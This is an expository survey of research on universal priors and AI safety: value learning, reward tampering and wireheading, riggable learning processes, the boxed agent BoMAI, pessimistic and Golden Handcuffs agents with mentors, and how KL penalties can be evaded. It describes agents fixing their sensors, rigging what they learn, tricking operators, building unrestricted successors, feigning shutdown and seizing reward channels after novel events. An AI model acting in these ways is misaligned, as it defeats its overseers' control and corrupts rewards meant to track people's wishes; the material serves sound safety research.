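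### Dewey's value learner

Suppose the agent lives for a fixed number of steps. At each step it takes the action a for which this sum is highest:

Σₕ P(h | past, a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h runs over all complete histories and U over all utility functions in the pool. P(h | past, a) is the probability of history h, given the past, if the agent now takes action a. U(h) is the score of h under U, and P(U | h) is the weight the agent would give U after living through h.

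The formula evaluates each future using the weights the agent would have by then, not its present weights. *Value learners & wireheading* motivates this with a drone that can bring someone a sandwich at work or at home. Suppose the drone considers both places equally likely to be right, a correct delivery has utility 1, and phoning the customer first subtracts 0.1. Without phoning, its expected utility is 0.5. If it phones, it will know where to go, so its expected utility is 0.9. A drone that evaluated every future using its present weights would value any delivery at 0.5, whatever the customer had said, and would never phone.

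### A second prior

The formula contains two sets of beliefs. P(h | past, a) comes from a model of the environment. An agent like AIXI would use a universal mixture as this model, and the mixture's weights depend on the reference machine. P(U | h) is a rule for how evidence bears on values. The designer has to choose this rule separately, and a poor choice can do as much harm as a dogmatic prior.

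Suppose one utility function scores every history in which a robot never moves as 1 and all others as 0, and the rule for weighting utility functions gives this one a weight of 0.99 whatever happens. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, staying still is worth at least 0.99 and moving at most 0.01. The robot therefore stays still even if its beliefs about the world are perfect and it does not expect hell.

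A more sensible rule would apply Bayes' theorem to the utility functions, which requires probabilities for what the agent would observe if people had particular values. For example, a household robot's owner might press a button whenever it serves tea and never when it serves coffee. The owner prefers tea if the button means "thank you" and coffee if it means "stop doing this". If the robot initially treats thanks as three times as likely as a complaint, and the two drink preferences as equally likely, it gives tea a probability of 3/4 after one press. After a thousand presses the probability is still 3/4, because both explanations predicted every press.

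The robot could also watch the owner's face, but a smile helps only if the robot already assumes something about what smiles indicate. A spoken explanation requires a similar assumption about words. The robot can become excellent at predicting presses, smiles and sentences without learning which drink the owner likes.

### Simplicity does not separate preferences from errors

A universal prior finds the laws behind a sequence by favouring short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favouring simplicity does not also find the right link between behaviour and values. They consider an agent that already knows a person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

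The agent has to split the person's observed policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce the person's policy. Without further assumptions, every reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed policy.

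A preference for simplicity does not rule out absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann give three that are easy to write down once the policy is known:

- The person wants nothing. The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it.
- The person wants exactly what they do. Each action they take has a reward of 1, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do. Each action they take has a reward of −1, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

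Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's policy, so any pair that fits the person also describes the policy and cannot be much simpler than it. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, so each is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

The true pair is probably much longer. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. If the true pair needs 1,000 bits beyond the policy and an absurd pair needs 50, the true pair has 2^(−950) times the weight of the absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is longer, citing evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, which suggests that the policy alone does not determine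 them.

Another result does not depend on this conjecture. If the reward function in the true pair has its sign reversed, and the planner reverses it again before planning, the two reversals cancel and the policy stays the same. The new pair's program is only a few instructions longer or shorter than the true pair's. Suppose a value learner considers only these two pairs. If their weights are equal, the reward functions cancel and every action is equally good to the agent, much as under the indifference prior. If the true pair is one bit shorter, its weight is 2/3 and the agent pursues what the person wants, but if it is one bit longer, the agent works against the person.

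Ordinary behaviour can also fit opposite preferences without such an artificial planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

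An observer could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards. People would then usually agree on what she wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people agree only because they already share assumptions about what people want and how they reason. Inspecting the procedure in Alice's head might also show what she wants, if the observer could tell which part of it represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour. Telling them apart again requires an assumption about what the parts mean.

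### How far the result depends on the language

The lengths of these descriptions depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the steps of their proof, such as reversing a sign or searching for the highest reward, add only a few bits. Most familiar languages should qualify, since a short loop can do the search. In a contrived language, the symbol 0 could stand for the person's true pair, and all other pairs could need extremely long programs. A simplicity prior based on that language would identify the person's preferences correctly. But another language could use the same symbol for the pair with the opposite preferences.

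Value learning fails with ordinary languages, whereas the known failures from AIXI's dogmatic prior come from contrived machines, and an ordinary language might be harmless there. To build a language in which value learning succeeds, someone would already have to know the right answer. This result requires only that a handful of operations be short, so it doesn't depend on a complete account of which machines are natural, although deciding how short the operations must be still takes judgement.

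Penalising running time does not solve the problem, because the pair in which the person wants nothing takes about as long to run as the policy itself and so would remain among the least penalised. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because in each absurd pair one of the two is trivial.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often and make random mistakes, but a learner that relies on it will mistake systematic biases for preferences. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises a different objection, that the usual method discards the hierarchical structure of a person's values by compressing them into a single scale of utility.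 The paper recommends a framework that also represents why the person values an outcome. Such a framework could rule out many absurd explanations, but its designer would have to supply the structure, because behaviour alone does not reveal it.

### Learning a utility function from rewards

Designers can also supply the link themselves by giving the agent rewards that it treats as evidence about a utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) developed this idea for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. A supervisor looks at the resulting state of the world and sends a reward equal to that state's true utility. As with the delusion box, the agent's action may have altered the sensor, so the reward it observes can differ from the one the supervisor sent.

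The agent has two probability distributions, B and C. B predicts the state each action will produce and the reward the sensor will then show. C gives the probability that each utility function is the true one. After observing a reward r in state s, the agent discards every utility function that does not assign s a utility of exactly r.

Value learning alone does not prevent reward seizure. After the agent updates on an observed reward r, all remaining utility functions assign the state the value r, so the agent's estimate of the state's utility always equals the reward on the sensor. Its expected utility therefore equals its expected reward, and it behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

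Everitt and Hutter solve this by restricting the agent to actions that keep B and C consistent. For every state s that the action might produce, and every reward r, the two distributions must agree:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that give s a utility of r. If an action would fix the agent's sensor at the maximum reward, B gives that reward probability 1. C does so only if every utility function the agent still considers possible gives the resulting state the maximum utility. Otherwise, the mismatch between B and C rules out the action, so the designers do not have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor.

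In a worked example, a chess program can keep its position neutral or lose. Two possible utility functions both score the neutral position 0, but the first scores losing −1 and the second scores it 1. The program assigns the first function twice the probability of the second.

| Action | Value without the condition | Value with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the position neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, with the sensor intact | −1/3 | −1/3 |
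| Lose, with the sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

Without the condition, the program loses deliberately and fixes its sensor at 1, because this reward would "prove" that losing is good. The condition forbids this action because B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter prove that among the permitted actions, the agent maximises expected utility according to C. It can still learn from the reward, but it cannot expect its beliefs to shift towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. They adapt this requirement from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which examines when a value-learning agent has a motive to interfere with the learning.

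The condition does not make C accurate. If the program instead considers the second function twice as likely, losing with an intact sensor is worth 1/3, so it loses on purpose. The reward of −1 then shows that it was wrong, because the designers have assumed that an intact sensor reports true utility. Over a longer lifetime, such rewards would correct its beliefs about the states it visits. But two utility functions that differ only in states it never visits would keep their original odds, like the two hypotheses about an untried slot machine.

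The two distributions also have to match exactly whenever the sensor is intact. If C gives a reward a probability of 1/3 and B gives it 0.33, the condition forbids an honest action. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B, using a few states in which the designers know that the sensor works. In an experiment with ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. The agent then usually had only honest actions available, while a reward maximiser always fixed its sensor at the maximum. Deriving C this way also carries over any bias in B, including bias from the reference machine. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether Solomonoff-style simplicity priors could supply both distributions and be consistent enough.

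Some utility functions in the pool may assign high utility to a high sensor reading. If a function always equals the reading, whether or not the sensor is intact, no observed reward can rule it out. Such a function is the proximal model recast as a hypothesis about values. Everitt and Hutter hope that these functions might have too little prior weight to matter, but that weight depends on how the designers describe the pool.

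### When the agent can steer what it learns

Dewey's formula gives the agent a reason to influence its own learning, because different histories lead to different weights for the utility functions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a safe learning process should have. The process is "unriggable" if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. It is "uninfluenceable" if facts about the environment determine the correct reward function and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse does not hold.

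The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, and who asks one parent for advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Being a banker is easier, so it brings a reward of 10, while being a doctor brings 1. The learning rule stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| Child's prior | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
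|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, either one can tell the child which career is right, but if they may disagree, the "right" career depends on whom the child asks. If the child already knows what each would say, asking the mother teaches it nothing and only selects the easier goal. The child would ask her even if doing so lowered its score by 1 point under both the banker and doctor goals, because it would still expect 9 points from asking her and 1 from asking the father.

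Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example on a small grid, where a program could walk to a parent and ask about a career before collecting money or a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program avoided them and went straight for the money. Its rule gave each career a probability of one half until it asked, so this route had an expected reward of 4.9. Under the goal both parents would have named, the same route earned a reward of −0.1.

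Every universal prior, whatever its reference machine, assigns some weight to worlds in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child's rule is always influenceable. The rule is also riggable unless the prior makes the two parents exactly equally likely to say "banker". If the probabilities are 0.52 for the mother and 0.50 for the father, asking the mother is worth 0.18 more, and the child will accept any smaller loss to ask her. The choice of reference machine therefore affects how strong the incentive is and which parent it favours.

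Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if it is tied to what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. On the grid, with all four combinations of answers equally likely, the ordinary program asked the father because he was closer. If the mother's answer was the correct one, it earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for a program tied to the default of asking the mother.

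Counterfactual value learning removes the incentive to rig the learning process but makes the prior more important, because the agent has to estimate what would have happened under a policy it may never follow. On-policy convergence does not guarantee that this estimate becomes accurate. Two environments can agree on everything the agent sees and still disagree about what would have happened under the other policy. The agent's observations then leave their relative odds unchanged from the prior, which depends on the choice of reference machine.

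An uninfluenceable learning process also has a practical drawback: designers must settle much of its content in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

### Trading beliefs against values

The prior over environments and the utility function can also compensate for each other. In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen suggests defining utility on the program that runs the world together with the agent's actions, because these determine everything that happens. An agent of this kind chooses its actions to maximise

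Σ w(q) · U(q, actions)

where q runs over the programs and w(q) is the weight of each. The weight and the utility appear only as a product. If we double the weight of one program and halve all the utilities in it, every action keeps the same value. (Rescaling all the weights so that they again add up to one does not affect the ranking of actions.) Evidence does not reveal the change either, since Bayes' rule multiplies the program's weight by the same factor in both versions.

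The dogmatic robot considers hell 100 times as likely as the ordinary mixture. Another robot might consider hell only a hundredth as likely as the ordinary mixture, but have a utility function that counts everything in the hell environment 10,000 times as much. Multiplying probability by utility weight gives the same ratio of 100 to 1 for both robots, so they stand still in the same situations. Nobody could tell from their behaviour whether they have a strange belief or a strange concern. The subjectivist view that the weights express how much an agent cares about each world relies on this fact.

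In ordinary AIXI, reward is part of the percept and counts equally in every environment that produces it. If utility can instead vary between environments with the same percepts, a sensible prior no longer guarantees sensible behaviour, because the utility function can reintroduce the bias that the prior avoids. A designer could also use the utility function to offset a bad prior, but would first have to know which environments the prior weights too heavily.

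The trade-off also affects an agent that learns from people. Alice could call because she thinks she is likely to win and wants money, or because she thinks she is likely to lose and wants to lose. Both explanations predict her choice equally well, so a value learner can swap one for the other without losing accuracy.

### AIXI with any utility function

Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions. Their agent can assign a utility to any history of actions and percepts, which need not include a reward. It still uses a universal mixture, but maximises expected utility instead of expected reward. One motivation is that people may want to specify an AI system's goal as a separate part instead of training the system through rewards.

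The utility function has to be continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future make an arbitrarily small difference to the total. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for continuous utility functions. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent without discounting receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. If some hypotheses predict that the history may end, the designer must also assign utilities to finite histories or choose a rule for handling the missing probability, such as the Choquet integral.

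The dogmatic prior also works on many of these agents if departing from the chosen policy leads to the percepts with the lowest utility still possible, instead of a reward of 0. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.01, departing is worth at most about 0.01 more than that worst outcome, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects doing so to be worth more than that. The construction requires a program that can find percepts close to the worst. These are easy to find if, for example, the utility function counts green pixels in a camera image.

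Wyeth and Hutter take the utility function as given. Their theorem guarantees an optimal policy whether the function captures human values or counts green pixels, but it doesn't show how to obtain a function that captures human values. Because the utility function depends on actions and percepts, it can also give a high score to a history in which the agent has covered its camera with a green picture.

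Dewey's agent fits into the same framework. Armstrong and colleagues point out that, for learned reward functions, one can average the functions in the pool using the weights that each complete history would give them. The result is a single fixed function that leads to the same behaviour. Mathematically, the designer of a value learner has therefore already chosen one utility function by choosing the pool and the rule for updating its weights.

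## Priors and overrides designed for safety

A value learner works only if its designers already know a lot about how evidence bears on values. A more modest aim is to accept an imperfect reward and keep the agent from doing irreversible harm while pursuing it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and their co-authors have tried to use the agent's prior for this. In their designs, a human or another trusted mentor makes some of the agent's decisions, and the prior determines how the agent makes the rest.

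### A sealed room and a charge for memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward. BoMAI acts in episodes and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and its remaining steps all give a reward of 0.

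Gaining power outside the room would therefore not help BoMAI. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then BoMAI has received all of the episode's rewards. That power might increase its rewards in later episodes, but BoMAI gives those rewards no weight.

That is the agent's real situation, but BoMAI acts on its model of it, and two models can fit the same data. In one, the reward is the number the operator typed. In the other, it is the number in a memory cell of the computer, which someone could still change after the operator leaves. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later rewrites the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, which model the agent favors depends on the prior, as with the distal and proximal models of a reward camera.

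Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a prior that favours models in which the outside world does not change during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine with two work tapes. One tape is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. During an episode, the machine can use only the other tape, which has ℓ cells. The prior multiplies the model's weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. An accurate model can keep the state of the room in these cells and postpone computing what happens outside until the episode is over. A model in which an episode's rewards depend on the outside effects of that episode's actions has to compute those effects during the episode, which should take more cells and so lower its weight.

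Suppose the memory-cell model uses ten more cells than the model with the typed reward, but its program is 20 bits shorter, which multiplies its relative weight by 2^20. If β is 1/2, the ten extra cells divide that weight by 2^10, so the memory-cell model ends up with 2^10 times the weight of the typed-reward model. If β is 1/16, they divide it by 2^40, and the typed-reward model ends up with 2^20 times the weight of the memory-cell model. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model instead of a mixture, so the model with less weight has no influence on its plans.

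To explore, BoMAI hands whole episodes to a human mentor, with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

### What the boxed agent's theorem assumes

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions cause during the same episode. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof relies on the "Space Requirements Assumption" that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during episodes than a perfectly accurate model does.

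The assumption is plausible because simulating the room and the world should take more memory than simulating the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked at agents that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and found that the agents' memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept, and it provides little evidence about the most memory-efficient Turing machine that could predict a human operator's replies.

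If the assumption is true, the theorem holds however the prior weights program lengths, because a small enough β makes one extra memory cell outweigh any advantage in length. But how small β has to be depends on the reference machine. To keep the chance of failure below one per cent, the proof requires the true model to have at least 100 times the combined weight of all models that use more memory. If the program for the true model has 700 bits, β must be about 2^(−707), or 2^(−727) on a machine where that program is 20 bits longer. Nobody knows the length of the true program, so a designer could not check whether a given β was small enough.

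Cohen awarded small prizes for objections to the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for a comment about the short description length of simulated aliens who predict accurately. The malign-prior argument is based on the same concern. Penalising memory use may not remove this concern, because a simulated civilisation could do most of its reasoning between episodes, when use of the unlimited tape is not penalised, and carry only a short plan into the next episode.

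The theorem also doesn't bound how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They add that BoMAI has an incentive to give the operator convincing answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), contrasts BoMAI with AIXI, which "would eventually seek arbitrary power" to intervene in its own reward. According to the paper, this behaviour follows straightforwardly from the instruction to maximise reward, but AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior is an exception.

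### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that does not need a sealed room. An agent that is 95 per cent pessimistic collects its most probable models of the world until it assigns them a combined probability of more than 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value across these models. It calls on a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of calling on the mentor tends to zero.

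The safety proof relies on a hell environment. For any event E that has never happened, this environment behaves exactly like the true one until E happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. As with the dogmatic prior, experience before E never changes the relative odds of the two environments. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include the hell environment in its worst case, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The agent doesn't need to be told what E is, but E must be recognisable from the history within limits on computing time and memory that the designers set in advance.

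The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most the share of belief the agent may ignore, divided by the twin's prior weight. If the twin's program is 120 bits long, the agent may ignore only about 2^(−127) of its belief if we want a 99 per cent guarantee that this won't happen. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period of mentor-led actions would raise the weight of the true world, and the twin's weight with it.

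A pessimistic agent can still learn to do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, produce similar caution in an agent that maximises ordinary expected value. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. If L is 1,000, the true rewards occupy about the top thousandth of the range the prior allows. The agent learns to expect rewards near the top of that range, so it could lose far more than it could gain.

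Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.8 per step and discovers a scheme that would probably earn 1 per step. It assigns probability p to the scheme leading to a reward of −1,000 per step forever. The scheme's expected reward is then about 1 − 1,001p per step, so the robot rejects it if p is above roughly one in 5,000.

At every step, the agent also calculates the highest value it can attain under its universal mixture. If this value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for that step. If L is 1,000, the mentor steps in by the time every available plan has a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to −L forever.

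Mentors also do the exploring. At step t, if no mentor is already in control, the agent hands over to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for a period proportional to the logarithm of t. Handovers slowly become rarer. With a discount factor of 0.99, each period around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the next begins on average about 100 steps after it ends, so mentors choose roughly 70 per cent of the actions. Around step 10^12, they still choose about 4 per cent.

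Ebtekar and Cohen bound the agent's regret relative to any mentor that it selects with at least some fixed probability. They define regret at each step as the amount by which the best such mentor's value exceeds the agent's. The expected sum of squared regrets over the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) times the logarithm of T, so the average squared regret per step tends to zero. They measure regret from the agent's current history, as asymptotic optimality does, so the agent's safety needs a separate proof.

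They also prove that the expected number of safety handovers over the agent's entire life is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment. Each handover requires the agent to give a noticeable probability to a negative reward, or to an end of its percepts, in the near future. When neither occurs, the hypotheses that predicted it lose weight. As with Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors, only the logarithm of w matters, because the agent is making forecasts about its own behaviour. Its confidence that no negative reward will ever come can grow more slowly than any computable function, but the proof needs only forecasts about the near future.

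### Why a universal prior must allow for ruin

The safety proof uses stopping complexity to measure how novel a moment is. The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts exactly at that moment. For example, "Halt the first time the robot leaves the building" is a short program, so the moment when the robot first leaves has a low stopping complexity. An uneventful moment may have no description shorter than its step number.

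The stopping probability of a moment is the chance that a program generated by coin flips halts at exactly that moment. A program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities of all moments in a history add up to less than one. Fewer than 1,000 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of one in 1,000 or more.

Ebtekar and Cohen combine two programs into a new environment. The first produces ordinary percepts. The second, the watcher, reads the history and has no effect until it halts, after which the environment gives a reward of −L at every step. Every universal machine can run two programs side by side, so the universal mixture contains all such combinations. Each combination is longer than its two programs together only by a fixed piece of code that joins them.

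Before the watcher halts, the combined environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary program, so experience cannot lower its weight relative to that program. Once the watcher has halted at the present moment, the probability that −L will now continue forever is therefore at least that moment's stopping probability, reduced by a factor for the joining code. This holds however long the agent has received good rewards.

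For example, suppose the joining code takes 10 bits and a 20-bit watcher halts when some event E happens. Immediately after E, the agent assigns a probability of at least 2^(−30), about one in a billion, to receiving −L forever. If L is 2^31, or about two billion, the expected loss lowers the value of every plan to −1 or below. An action that would cause E is therefore also worth −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when some action is worth more than −1, so it chooses a different action.

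Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that decides whether E has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a constant C that does not depend on E, then the agent's own choices never bring about E before a mentor has done so. If L is 1,024 times this threshold, the agent also leaves the next 36 occurrences to its mentors, but it might bring about the 38th.

### How this differs from the dogmatic prior

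This argument uses the same kind of hell environment as the dogmatic prior. The dogmatic prior needs an unusual machine to make hell very probable, but the Golden Handcuffs agent can use any universal prior, even one that makes hell very improbable, because a large enough L still makes the expected loss large. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing two billion deters the agent more than a 99 per cent chance of losing at most 1.

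On an ordinary machine, programs that punish a new action and programs that reward it may nearly cancel out. With Golden Handcuffs they can't, because the best possible reward is 1 and the worst is −L. The design deliberately relies on the pattern of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a huge loss dominates the decision, so the agent would lose this protection if it ignored very small probabilities.

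The dogmatic prior also ties hell to departures from a single policy, whereas for the Golden Handcuffs agent the danger follows any event with a short enough description. A mentor can also help this agent rule out the danger. If the mentor causes the event and ordinary rewards continue, that refutes the hypotheses that predicted −L from that moment.

Mentors can free the agent from a dogmatic prior in the same way, as long as one of them departs from the dogmatic policy. The performance bound holds whenever the prior gives the true environment positive weight. A machine with seven bits of dogmatic bias could keep an ordinary AIXI motionless forever. For the agent with mentors, the same seven bits raise the limit on safety handovers by about 485,000 steps when L is 1,000 and the discount factor is 0.99.

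### What still depends on the machine

The condition L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C) applies to every universal machine, but K(E) and C depend on the machine the designers choose. If the catastrophe's description is 20 bits longer on another machine and C is the same, L has to be 2^20, or about a million, times larger. For any fixed L, there is a universal machine on which a given catastrophe's description is too long for the guarantee to cover it.

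A larger L also makes the agent more dependent on its mentors. The table continues the example above, with a discount factor of 0.99, one mentor and a 700-bit program for the true environment. The performance bound is informative only when it is below 1, because the average squared shortfall can never exceed 1.

| | 20-bit watcher | 40-bit watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Required L | About 2 billion | About 2 quadrillion |
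| Probability of −L forever that is certain to cause a handover | One in a billion | One in 10^15 |
| Limit on expected safety handovers | About 10^14 | About 10^20 |
| Steps before the performance bound is informative | About 10^66 | About 10^102 |

These are worst-case limits, and the agent might do much better. But some dependence on mentors is unavoidable, because the safety result applies to the event "another step has passed", which has a very short description. Mentors must therefore choose every action during an initial period whose length grows almost in proportion to L.

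The safety condition has the advantage of not depending on the complexity of the true environment, unlike the corresponding bound for the pessimistic agent. A designer could also choose a machine on which the most worrying kinds of event have short descriptions, so that a smaller L would cover them. However, the number of short programs is limited, and the guarantee is most valuable for catastrophes that nobody has thought to describe. Designers cannot calculate L for those catastrophes because they do not have a value for K(E).

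### Limitations of Golden Handcuffs

The agent is uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen note that one could restrict its prior as Cohen and Hutter did, to guard against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm would still be very slow. They suggest that existing machine-learning methods might be adaptable if large neural networks do approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and say that only experiments can show whether the trade-off between performance and safety is acceptable for real tasks.

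The agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad. If curing a disease would require a result that has a short description and that none of the mentors could achieve, the agent will not produce it. More capable or adventurous mentors would help, but they would also have to be safe. Each mentor has to take over from whatever situation the agent or another mentor has left, so a policy that is safe when followed from the start may not be safe when it begins in the middle of someone else's plan.

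The agent could also build a successor that lacks its restrictions. A mentor who later takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The proof rules out building such a successor only if the act has a short enough description and no mentor has done it before.

Another concern is that the agent plans as if no mentor would ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it to an agent built to assume its off button does nothing. That agent has no reason to protect the button, and might pretend to be switched off if it learned that people would otherwise scrap it. They expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because the agent's own loss of confidence triggers the handover, but have no proof.

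### When a universal prior weakens a safeguard

Environments that copy the past and then change can also make an agent less safe. A common way to restrain a reward-maximising agent is to penalise it for straying from a trusted policy. Developers used this method to train ChatGPT, with a model that predicts human text as the trusted policy. They measure the distance between the two policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the predictive model gives an action a probability of one in 1,000 and the agent takes it with certainty, the divergence is about 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the model gives the action zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

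*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail when the agent stays close to a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person rather than to the person themselves. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator is unsure and gives pressing it a probability of 0.5 per cent. An agent that presses the button 0.5 per cent of the time is at zero distance from the imitator but infinite distance from the person.

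For an imitator with a universal prior, this uncertainty is greatest when something new happens. Any model of the person can be changed so that, after a new event E, the person starts acting to maximise the agent's reward. The changed model predicts the same actions as the original until E happens, so no amount of earlier data can reduce its weight relative to the original's. Its program is Δ bits longer, to describe E, the agent's utility function, a search for a policy that scores well on that function, and the minimum score the policy must reach.

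At least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief therefore predicts near-optimal reward-seeking after E. Switching to this behaviour uses up at most about Δ bits of divergence over the rest of the agent's life. If Δ is 100, a lifetime budget of 70 nats is enough to allow the switch. The agent can behave normally until E happens and then pursue reward in a way that no trusted person would. If the surest way to keep getting full reward is to take control of the reward channel, as in the 2022 argument about advanced agents, the penalty might not prevent the agent from doing so.

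In Golden Handcuffs, the possibility that the world changes after E deters the agent, whereas here the possibility that the person changes after E allows the agent to act. Both arguments apply to every universal prior, but the reference machine determines how many extra bits it takes to describe the change. On a machine where E takes 20 more bits to describe, the Golden Handcuffs agent needs a larger L, and the imitator allows less reward-seeking after E.

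More training data would improve the imitator's predictions of the person in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events will keep occurring. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training sets.

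Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, but using it does not solve the problem. An agent with such a budget raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if the budget limits its distance from the trusted person rather than from an imitator.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic rating system. Mixtral played the student and also served as the policy the agent was meant to stay close to. When allowed to diverge from that policy by 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and the rating system gave an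 empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added little.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent also shifted towards silence, though less consistently. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85 per cent. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

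The experiment shows that an agent can exploit simple behaviour to which its base model assigns a low but nonzero probability. It does not confirm that the highest-reward policies are simple in general, and Mixtral is not a universal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to show the failure the theorem describes.

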